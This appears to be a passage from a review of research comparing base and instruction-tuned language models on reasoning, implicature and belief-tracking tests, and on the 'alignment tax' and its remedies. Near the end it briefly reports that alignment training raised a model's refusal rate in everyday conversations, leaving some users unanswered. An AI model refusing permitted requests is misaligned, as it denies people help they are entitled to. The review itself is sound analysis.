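A much smaller experiment compared how well base and tuned models choose a word that depends on a later one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B parameters openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", because "accountant" should follow. In a second task, the opening describes five dogs, four of which leave, and ends with "Now there". The right next word is "is", because one dog remains.

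From 1.7B parameters upward, the base models were slightly better than the tuned models at the first task, producing "an" where it belonged more often. The tuned models were clearly better at the second task. Both kinds did well when the answer was "are", but only the tuned models eventually did well when it was "is".

Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data. The first task resembles ordinary text, which fits FLAN's weak results on sentence completion, while the second involves arithmetic, a common focus of tuning. However, the base models could do the arithmetic, and gave the right number of animals even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. They struggled to choose a verb that matched a number they had not yet written, which a test that scored only the number would have missed. In the second task, only the tuned models' prompt began with an instruction to repeat and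 complete the sentence, but Hanna and Ameisen report that removing it made little difference.

### Are base models better at mathematics and medicine?

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report large leads for base models. They tested eight pairs of models, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and scored them by pass@20. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, base models won seven of the eight zero-shot comparisons, by as much as 32.7 points. On MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, base models won six of eight. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the advantage of tuning is unstable and depends heavily on the evaluation.

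The second half of that conclusion applies to the researchers' own comparison, because the two kinds of model did not get equally varied attempts. For base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most likely first tokens and completes an answer from each by always choosing the most likely next token, so all 20 answers start differently. For tuned models, they used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05.

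Temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling, and here that power is 20. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 3,300:1. Most of a tuned model's 20 attempts were probably near copies, which makes its pass@20 close to a pass@1.

This favours the base models throughout, but it does not explain the size of the GSM8K gap. The gap nearly vanished when the prompt contained eight worked examples:

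| GSM8K, pass@20 (%) | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The tuned models' scores make it hard to believe Munjal and colleagues' interpretation of this result, that tuned models rely on examples to reason well. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat the tuned Kimi-K2 by 17 points, although Kimi-K2 is more than a thousand times larger. The same Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on MATH-500, which has much harder problems.

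A more likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to read many correct answers. The tuned models had to return JSON, a structured data format, with their reasoning in one field and a short answer in another. Base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the answer. Worked examples show a model how to present an answer as well as how to reason, so they would fix a reading problem too. Running both models' outputs through the same extractor would help settle this, but Munjal and colleagues report no such test. With eight examples, the tuned models led by an average of half a point across all eight pairs, close to the GPT-4 result.

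The choice of grader also changed the results on MATH-500. The Qwen3-14B base model led its tuned version by 10.8 points with the standard grader but by 0.8 with another, Math-Verify. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's lead fell from 12.4 points to zero, and for Kimi-K2 a small lead moved from one version to the other. Munjal and colleagues inspected outputs and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because it used a different typesetting command, and that both graders had rejected the letter C because the answer key had it in brackets.

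Two small models still showed gains after the change of grader. Tuning raised Llama3-3B from 33.6% to 64.2% and SmolLM-3B from 70.2% to 81.8%, as graded by Math-Verify, even though the base models' attempts were more varied. The small extractor may have missed some of the base models' answers, but these results suggest that the harm FLAN found in models below 8B does not occur in all small models. However, MATH-500 is a different kind of test, since developers often include mathematics in their tuning data.

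Munjal and colleagues also describe tuned models as brittle because their scores fell on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of problems altered so that the original solution method no longer works. Kimi-K2's score dropped from 94.2% to 76.3%. But they don't report base-model scores on the altered problems, so their results don't show that tuning caused the drop. Scores depended on the grader here too. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% with one grader and 68.1% with the other.

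Some of the published MedCalc scores are probably wrong. The SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models come from different developers, yet their zero-shot scores are identical in six of seven categories. The Qwen3-0.6B base model's one-shot scores also match the Qwen3-8B base model's zero-shot scores to two decimal places. It is safer to set aside the matched pairs for all four models.

In the remaining four zero-shot comparisons, the base model led in three by 6 to 10 points and trailed in one by 3. With one worked example, it led in all four by 3 to 19 points. Because an example also shows the answer format, answers that the scoring program failed to read are a less convincing explanation here than for GSM8K.

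The difference in sampling could still account for much of this lead. Many of MedCalc's questions about diagnosis, risk and severity ask for a total on a clinical points scale, which is usually a small whole number. A model that guessed at random among ten totals would hit the right one at least once in 20 tries 88% of the time. A laboratory value calculated from a formula is much harder to guess. In the four usable pairs tested without examples, the base models averaged 85% on diagnosis against 67% for the tuned models, but 56% on laboratory calculations against 60%. This pattern is consistent with lucky guessing but does not prove it. The obvious test is to give tuned models the same sampling method, which Munjal and colleagues leave to future work.

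### Which checkpoint counts as the base model?

Even with identical prompts and scoring, the measured effect of instruction tuning depends on where pretraining ends. Many developers now follow the main stage with midtraining, a shorter period of next-token training on selected data, and release the result as the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives scores after each stage. The 7B model's main stage covered 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining brought the total to 6 trillion. Before any instruction tuning, midtraining raised the model's score on one group of benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8, and a further stage, which trained it to handle longer texts, lowered the score to 54.4.

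*How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for an earlier model in the family, the 1B OLMo 2, on a test of writing how-to procedures. The model scored 1.59 at the end of the main stage, 6.39 after midtraining (the released base model) and 5.96 after tuning. The tuned model's score is almost four times the first score but slightly below the second, so the apparent effect of tuning depends on the starting point, and developers do not all draw the line between pretraining and tuning in the same place. The small drop from the released base model means little by itself, since a 1B model is near the bottom of this scale and the tuned 32B OLMo 3 scored 43.16.

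## Tests of implied meaning

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. If Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work", he has declined without saying so. The standard account of implicature comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (Kim, Taylor and Kang, 2023) summarises it in four maxims: cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the conversation needs. Juan's reply looks irrelevant, but Esther assumes he is cooperating, so she looks for a way it could answer her question. She finds one because she knows that work usually comes before parties.

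Tuned and base models score about the same on exams when the prompt includes worked examples. The first large comparison on implicature found a much bigger difference, about ten points in its best-matched pair of models. Newer base models do far better on the same test than the base models in that comparison.

### Six hundred indirect answers

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses 718 short exchanges from an existing collection. Each has a question, an indirect reply and a yes-or-no label for the reply's meaning. The paper tests models on 600 of them and draws worked examples from the other 118.

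The researchers turned each test exchange into two sentences that differ only in the last word, "yes" or "no". Each sentence reports Esther's question and Juan's reply, then states what the reply means. A model passes if it gives the coherent sentence the higher probability. This is likelihood scoring with two candidate answers, so guessing earns 50%. The researchers averaged results over six prompt templates. Three were ordinary sentences like these, and three put the question, the reply and its meaning on labelled lines.

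Twenty native English speakers also took the test, five for each exchange, and averaged 86.2%. Errors in the answer key explain some of the shortfall from 100%. On 30 exchanges, at most one of the five people agreed with the key, and Ruis and colleagues judged the key wrong on 18 of these. In one of the 18, the key gives "no" as the meaning of "I'm drowning in work" in reply to "Are you busy?".

| Model | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
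|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, base | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| OPT-13B, base | 61.0 | 67.4 |
| T0 11B, tuned | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5 11B, tuned | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| text-davinci-001, tuned | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| text-davinci-003, tuned | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4, tuned | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The last three models come from OpenAI. GPT-4 rose to 86.5%, level with the average person, when its five examples included written reasoning.

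In a control experiment, GPT-4 scored 65.5% with five examples when it saw only the replies, because a reply such as "Do fish swim?" reveals the answer by itself. The best base models scored 65% to 69% when they saw both the question and the reply, so their scores are poor evidence that they were connecting the two.

### One instruction per dataset or one per example

The instruction-tuned models T0 and Flan-T5 did no better than the base models. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to the kind of instructions in the models' training data. Both were trained on public datasets in which all the examples share one instruction or a few templates. The OpenAI models and Cohere's "command" models were trained on data in which each example has its own instruction. Ruis and colleagues conclude that tuning on individual instructions is important for understanding implicature, and they suspect that the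 benefit comes from the variety of tasks.

T0's scores only weakly support that conclusion. With five examples in the prompt, the 3B version of T0 scored 46.7% on average, and its score on each type of implicature was the same with all six templates. BlenderBot, a model tuned on dialogue, scored about 46.7% at one size and 53.3% at another. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no". The 11B version of T0 scored 47.0%, which nearly fits this pattern. If a model gives the same answer to every question, its score doesn't show whether it understands implicatures. Flan-T5's scores are more informative because they don't follow this pattern.

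Ruis and colleagues also did not test the base models from which T0 and Flan-T5 were made, so their claim about instructions rests on comparing models that differ in size, data and developer. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain without a controlled experiment. They argue that the ten models in the successful group came from two companies, probably differed in many ways, and shared one obvious feature that the other models lacked. But the companies had not disclosed how they trained most of these models, so the group may have shared other features, such as training on human preferences.

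### The Cohere pair

Cohere's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company made its command models by tuning its own base models. Ruis and colleagues tested the 52B pair with several numbers of examples. They also ran a version in which the examples carried random answers, so that "I have to work" might mean yes:

| Examples in the prompt | Base (%) | Tuned (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
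| None | 58.5 | 60.2 | 1.7 |
| One | 63.0 | 72.8 | 9.8 |
| One, random answer | 58.3 | 72.0 | 13.7 |
| Five | 65.1 | 75.4 | 10.3 |
| Five, random answers | 60.5 | 73.5 | 13.0 |
| Thirty | 65.7 | 75.0 | 9.3 |

With no examples, the two models' scores differed by less than the standard deviation across templates, which was four to five points. A single example raised the tuned model's score by more than 12 points. The score rose nearly as much when the example's answer was random, so the model cannot have learned from that example how to interpret indirect replies. Ruis and colleagues infer that the example mainly showed the model that the sentence should end in "yes" or "no", and that without an example the model's probabilities for the two words were out of balance.

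Under this scoring method, a model with such an imbalance can fail an item even when the reply shifts its probabilities towards the correct answer. Suppose a model has a baseline preference for "yes" of three to one. The reply "I have to work" could double the odds of "no" and still leave "yes" more likely. Ruis and colleagues compared raw probabilities without correcting for this bias, so the 1.7-point difference probably understates the tuned model's advantage.

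The base model behaved differently. One example with a random answer did not improve its score, while one with the correct answer added 4.5 points. The model may have understood few implicatures at the start and learned something about the task from correct examples. But a base model predicts how a text will continue, so after several misread replies it may well predict another misreading. If so, random answers hid an ability the model had, and the 13-point differences are too large. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, so the rows with correct examples are the safer guide.

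Format clearly caused some of the base model's trouble, but it does not seem to explain the remaining ten points. With no examples, the base model averaged 62.4% on the three sentence templates and 54.6% on the three with labelled lines. With thirty examples, it averaged 65.8% and 65.6%, so the layout no longer mattered, but it was still nine points behind the tuned model. The tuned model's lead was also about the same on easy and hard items. With five examples, it led by nine points on replies that mean much the same in any context, such as "Some" in answer to "You know all these people?", and by ten points on replies that depend on the situation, such as "I've gotta get up early" in answer to an offer of a nightcap. If tuning had taught only a few stock phrases, the lead should have been larger on the first kind.

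The tuned model also led in a smaller Cohere pair, with 6B parameters, by 9.0 points with no examples and 7.7 with five. The near-tie between the 52B models with no examples is thus the exception, and is consistent with the larger tuned model having a problem with the answer format. Together, the pairs suggest that Cohere's tuning improved scores on this test by eight to ten points. They do not show that giving each example its own instruction caused the improvement, because Cohere had no version tuned with one instruction per dataset for comparison.

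### Scoring GPT-4 and the effect of written reasoning

GPT-4 and ChatGPT, unlike the other models, were scored on written answers instead of likelihoods because OpenAI did not release their probabilities. Ruis and colleagues had them write "yes" or "no" and added an instruction to choose one even when unsure. These changes could affect scores considerably. Kim and colleagues ran text-davinci-003 on the same 600 exchanges with their own prompts and scored its written answers. It got 63% with no examples and 71% with a few, both about eight points below its likelihood scores. Ruis and colleagues describe likelihood scoring as the more lenient method, so the scoring difference is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead over the base models.

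The form of the question also affected accuracy. When Ruis and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the same information but showed it both sentences at once, labelled A and B, and asked which was coherent, its accuracy with five examples fell from 80.5% to 64.0%.

Ruis and colleagues found that written reasoning helped the later OpenAI models but none of the six base models they tried it on. One question in their test is "Is there a bus I can get to the station?", with the reply "You can't rely on it". The expected answer is yes, since there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six templates, but got it right with five of them when it first wrote out what the speaker must mean. Kim and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 examples that worked through Grice's account step by step, and it reached 87%.

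GPT-3's score, by contrast, fell from 68.7% to 60.3% when its examples included reasoning. Cohere's 6B base model dropped to 29.2%, well below chance, because it often failed to finish with a yes or no. One tuned model, text-davinci-001, also lost seven points. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 with reasoning examples therefore reflects both how well each model understands the reply and how well it can write an argument that ends in the required form.

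### From pretraining to preference training

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of undisclosed training by using open models saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimization. It covers six models at all three stages, from OLMo 2, OLMoE and Llama 3.1 tuned with the Tülu 3 recipe, plus four Qwen3 base models.

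The task also demands more than a choice between yes and no, because the model has to explain in a paragraph what a speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to another. In one item, a colleague asks on a Friday evening, "Are you going to the gym?" One possible reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", and another is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?". Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved, with one question per reply, or two per item.

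GPT-4.1 then judged the models' explanations against the references, first with marks out of ten and then in pairs. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and after preference training most models averaged 8 or more. In the paired comparisons, the later stage usually won:

| Model | Fine-tuned over base (%) | Preference-trained over fine-tuned (%) | Preference-trained over base (%) |
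|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 90 | 89 |

The largest OLMo 2 model is an exception because its fine-tuned version scored lower than the base model, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady rise at every size. In the two largest models, most of the improvement came with preference training.

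Some of the study's methods were meant to be fair to base models, and these would tend to shrink the measured gap. Every model received the same prompt, designed to get assistant-like answers from base models, and the tuned models were run without their own chat templates. The average scores also excluded answers that the judge considered nonsense, which probably helped the base models most.

Other features of the study could widen the measured gap. Explaining a joke in a paragraph tests writing as well as understanding, and a tuned model wrote the reference explanations while another, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. A model trained to write like an assistant could win on its wording alone. As a check, two people also judged 150 of the pairs. Their agreement with GPT-4.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.56 to 0.73 and was lowest when base models were compared with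 fine-tuned ones. That agreement is reasonable, but it does not rule out an effect of style, because people also favour well-presented answers.

At least one printed example shows a real difference in understanding. A painter with a heavy tray asks his brother to move a ladder, and one possible reply is "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The 7B OLMo 2 base model wrote that the brother was not necessarily offering to move the ladder. The preference-trained version correctly said that he was admitting the oversight and then offering to fix it. It is unclear how often the judge's verdicts were based on errors like this and how often on phrasing. The win rates are good evidence that tuned models explain implied meaning better, but weaker evidence of how much more of it they understand. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained all six sets of models, so another developer's methods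 might give a different pattern.

### Newer base models on the old test

Yu and colleagues also reran the original yes-or-no test, without examples, on recent base models. OLMo 2 scored 71.7% at 7B, 70.5% at 13B and 75.5% at 32B. Qwen3 base models scored 63.8% at 0.6B, 67.3% at 1.7B and 69.5% at 4B. The 7B OLMo 2 base model matched text-davinci-001 and beat the 175B GPT-3 by 14 points.

This overturns part of the earlier conclusion by Ruis and colleagues, who had found that pretraining alone left models close to chance when the prompt had no examples. They had projected that a base model following GPT-3's scaling trend would need about 642 billion parameters to match people. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger and better pretraining data. In their own explanation task, the Qwen3 1.7B base model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, outscored the 7B OLMo 2 base model, trained on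 about 4 trillion. Other explanations are possible, because the 600 exchanges had been public for some time and could have entered newer training data, and some developers now include questions with answers in pretraining. Yu and colleagues did not run the tuned versions on this test, so the current gap between base and tuned models on it is unknown.

### Related tests since 2025

Several recent tests of implied meaning cover only tuned models. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, tests eight. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models instructions that left something out, and without any examples they chose the sensible interpretation in 98%, 92% and 89% of cases, respectively. Small tuned models can still depend heavily on the prompt. In *DRInQ* (2026), prompts aimed at typical errors or at the steps of a listener's reasoning raised gpt-5-nano's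 score from 41% to 73%, while larger models' scores barely changed. Current assistants handle many implicatures well in these tests, but without base models for comparison, the tests can't measure how much of that ability comes from tuning.

Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the one Ruis and colleagues had proposed, holding the model fixed and varying the tuning data, though they varied the reasoning in the data rather than the instructions. In *Understand the Implication*, they trained three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on indirect answers. One version of each model learned only the correct label, and another learned to write a short explanation first. Training on explanations raised accuracy by 11 points on average, and by 16 points on other kinds of context-dependent meaning that the training had not covered, such as what a sentence takes for granted.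 However, the models trained on explanations also wrote one before each test answer, so the gain may come partly from reasoning during the test.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and tuned models on a related skill, tracking what other people believe. In a typical false-belief story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model must say where the owner will look for it. In a true-belief story, the owner knows where the object is. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved the smaller OLMo 2 models on false-belief stories. On true-belief stories, the training mostly made no difference, but the 32B model became markedly worse. The paper suggests that a model this large may have learned the usual plot, in which the owner is mistaken, and applied it even where it didn't fit. A model that always answers as if the owner is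 mistaken will do well on false-belief stories and badly on true-belief ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would have counted that habit as understanding.

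## Abilities that get worse after tuning

After tuning, a model can score lower than its base model on tasks that the tuning did not cover. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the score before tuning minus the score after:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model's weights before tuning and θ_safe is its weights afterwards. If a reading score falls from 70 to 52, the tax is 18 points. A negative tax is a gain.

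A lower score after tuning may mean that tuning overwrote weights an ability depended on, or only that it changed the model's default behaviour. Trying a second prompt helps to tell these apart. If the loss disappears when the prompt includes worked examples, the model still has the ability. If the loss remains, the ability may be gone, though a third prompt might still bring it back.

### Where the term comes from

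The term originally had a wider meaning. The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and the researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. It uses the term for any added burden of making a system safe, including delay and expense.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied it to measured performance. They put a 4,600-word prompt in front of each test question, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and compared scores with and without it. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they named context distillation. Its loss is

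*L*(θ) = D_KL(*p*_0(*X*|*C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*)),

which measures the gap between the original model's predictions for a text *X* after reading the conversations *C* and the new model's predictions without them.

Small models trained on Python wrote noticeably worse programs with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models wrote better ones. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation each lowered scores slightly at all model sizes. Changing the format of the questions affected scores much more than either did.

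The prompt did not change any weights, so forgetting cannot explain why the small models got worse at programming. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused them. An alignment tax can therefore appear without training, and researchers who find one after training need to check for the same kind of confusion.

### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues found larger declines when they trained GPT-3 on human preferences. The table gives scores for the 175B models on four public benchmarks. SQuAD, like DROP, is a reading test scored by F1.

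| Benchmark | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | 4 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 0 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | 4 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | 15 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
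| French to English | 0 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | 15 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

When the prompt included examples, reinforcement learning without pretraining text lowered scores by about 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. The reinforcement learning models in the third and fourth score columns started from a supervised model trained slightly differently from the one in the second column.

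Supervised tuning lowered GPT-3's score on DROP from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, the tuned model scored 35.9, slightly higher than GPT-3 did, so tuning had changed its default behavior but it could still read the passages and work out the answers.

The tuned model may have done badly without examples because of how DROP is scored. One question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44," its reply contains all three reference words, but they make up only a quarter of it. The word-level F1 score is 2 × 0.25 × 1/(0.25 + 1), or 0.4, even though the answer is correct. A model that has learned to write full sentences would lose points this way until examples showed it that a short phrase was enough.

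The losses in translation are harder to explain as a matter of format, because examples reduced them only slightly. The model trained without pretraining text was about 15 points behind GPT-3 with no examples and 13 behind with fifteen. On SQuAD, four examples narrowed the gap only from 21 points to 18. Of the losses in the study, these are the most likely to reflect forgetting, but they don't prove it, since F1 and BLEU scores depend on particular wordings and a strongly trained style could persist despite a few examples.

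### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI's remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The full objective, which training maximises, is

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_SFT(*y*|*x*))] + γ E[log π(*z*)].

As in ordinary PPO, the *r* term is the reward and the β term is the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. In the new last term, log π(*z*) is the log-probability that the model in training, π, gives to *z*, a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Maximising this term minimises the pretraining loss. The weight γ sets how much the term counts, and a γ of zero gives plain reinforcement learning. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 for all three model sizes.

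With examples in the prompt, the extra term removed all of the loss on SQuAD and HellaSwag and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it removed most of the loss on SQuAD and translation but only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. The small recovery on DROP fits the answer-format explanation, because predicting web text would not teach a model to answer a question in three words when the prompt has no examples.

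Strengthening the drift penalty did not eliminate the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in the 1.3B model by raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and measuring drift from GPT-3 itself. A likely reason for the result is that the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's predictions on other kinds of text, which the γ term covers directly.

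Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time and, in the smallest model, undid much of the gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA with six example questions, the 1.3B model gave true and informative answers 52% of the time without the pretraining text and 29% with it, compared with 19% for GPT-3 of that size. At 175B, the pretraining text lowered the rate only from 75% to 69%. Labellers' preferences hardly changed, so OpenAI's main evaluation, which relied on those preferences, would not have revealed this loss.

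### Does the tax disappear in large models?

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52B parameters on human preferences, with no pretraining text mixed in, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC. Small models lost accuracy on many tests, which the researchers describe as a severe tax. But with no examples in the prompt, the 13B and 52B models scored higher than their base models, except on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With examples, they scored about the same as their base models.

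The gain without examples is therefore weak evidence that tuning added knowledge. If it had, the tuned models should also have scored higher when both were given examples. Tuning probably taught them how to answer a question without examples, and the base models did just as well once they had examples. GPT-4's exam average, also measured with worked examples, barely changed after tuning.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that size protects a model from these losses because larger networks forget less when they learn something new. Google's FLAN experiments also found losses in small models and gains in large ones. But size alone cannot be enough to prevent losses, because the 175B GPT-3 was much larger than any of Anthropic's models and still lost 18 points on SQuAD before OpenAI added pretraining text to the tuning.

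The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. InstructGPT's largest losses were on tasks where the model writes an answer and a program compares its wording with a reference. Most of Anthropic's seven benchmarks are multiple choice, and TriviaQA, the only one where scores did not improve, requires a written answer. A change in how a model phrases its answers would lower its scores most on tests of written answers, which fits the results of both studies. The two companies also used different training methods, so this comparison cannot confirm the explanation.

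### Averaging weights and protecting gradients

More recent work has looked for cheaper remedies. One is to average the weights from before and after tuning, as in Lin and colleagues' *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). In its simplest form, the new model's weights are

θ = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after,

where λ is between 0 and 1. It requires no further training, and a developer can try several values of λ in an afternoon.

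Sun and colleagues compared averaging with other remedies. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further safety training on 10,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization. StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and IFEval tests whether it follows checkable instructions. MMLU and SimpleQA both test knowledge, MMLU with multiple-choice questions and SimpleQA with questions that require short written answers.

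| Version of the model | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| After safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| With averaged weights | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 1.0 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |

Averaging recovered 78% of the loss on IFEval but erased 38% of the gain on StrongReject. It moves the whole model partway back to where it started, so it also undoes some of the changes developers wanted.

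Gradient projection is the researchers' own method, and it tests a theory of where the tax comes from. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights alters a loss fastest. If the step that improves safety also points partly in a direction that affects general ability, each update will damage that ability a little. The method therefore computes gradients on small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and removes their directions from the safety gradient *g*:

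*g̃* = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*).

The columns of *U* are unit vectors that span the protected directions. A small enough step along −*g̃* leaves the general losses unchanged to a first approximation. The protected directions shift as the weights change, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

Projection recovered 60% of the IFEval loss and kept most of the safety gain. This supports the idea that interference between gradients causes part of the loss, though Sun and colleagues do not claim it causes all of it. The remaining 40% could come from directions that two small datasets do not capture, or from a conflict between the safety examples and IFEval.

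The pattern of losses also gives some reason to suspect that safety training changed the model's default way of responding. Its score fell 24 points on following instructions but only 2 on MMLU, where the model just picks an option. The model probably still understood requests for, say, two paragraphs or all lowercase, but had learned to reply in a style that didn't follow them. Running IFEval with several different prompts would help check this.

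### Which preference data do the damage?

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, examined whether the choice of training examples causes these losses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, then averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics. Training on all the harmlessness data lowered the average by 5.4 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, while training on a random 5% of the data lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively.

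Llama still got most of the benefit from 5% of the data. The share of new pairs in which it gave the preferred answer a higher probability rose by 7.0 points with that sample and by 8.7 points with the full data. Most of Llama's loss of ability therefore came from training after it had made most of this gain.

They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two answers. The measure is the difference in average log-probability per token,

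Δ*p* = (1/|*y_w*|) log π_ref(*y_w*|*x*) − (1/|*y_l*|) log π_ref(*y_l*|*x*),

where π_ref is the starting model, *y_w* the preferred answer, *y_l* the rejected one and |*y*| an answer's length in tokens. They divided the data into five equal groups by the size of this difference, with extra weight where the model already agreed with people, and trained a separate Llama model on each. The group with the smallest differences cost 0.1 points on the benchmarks and raised preference accuracy by 3.3. The group with the largest cost 3.5 points and raised it by only 1.8.

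The model also learned least from the most damaging pairs. Kim, Lian and colleagues explain that training on a pair the model already ranks correctly changes its weights but teaches it little, while reversing a very wrong ranking requires a large change. Pairs with a large difference in length also did more damage, though less consistently. Training on 5% of the data, selected by combining these measures with one of word overlap, lowered Llama's score by 0.9 points and Qwen's by 0.1.

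Both of these 2026 studies started from models that their developers had already tuned. They therefore measure losses from further training and don't measure what Llama or Qwen lost between the base model and the first tuned release.

### Alignment training without a measured loss

OpenAI found no loss at all in a study with another kind of baseline. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with realistic conversations. The reward for these depended on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same computation, on the standard mixture alone:

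| Benchmark | Standard mixture (%) | With 5% alignment data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 |

The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro were statistically significant, and the other two were within the margin of error.

Neither column is a base model, which limits what the comparison can show. Let *B* be the base model's score, *S* the score after standard training and *T* the score with the alignment data. The full tax is

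*B* − *T* = (*B* − *S*) + (*S* − *T*).

The study measures only *S* − *T*. If reinforcement learning in general made models worse at some task, the decline would affect both models and cancel out. The study does show that a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning can devote 5% of that training to alignment without lowering the model's scores on these tests.

It is less clear that the alignment data caused the gains. Two training runs can end with somewhat different scores by chance, and error bars computed over test questions do not include that variation. The alignment data also raised the refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%, a change that science and coding benchmarks do not measure. Some of the refused users would have received an answer from the other model.

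### Predicting what people do in games

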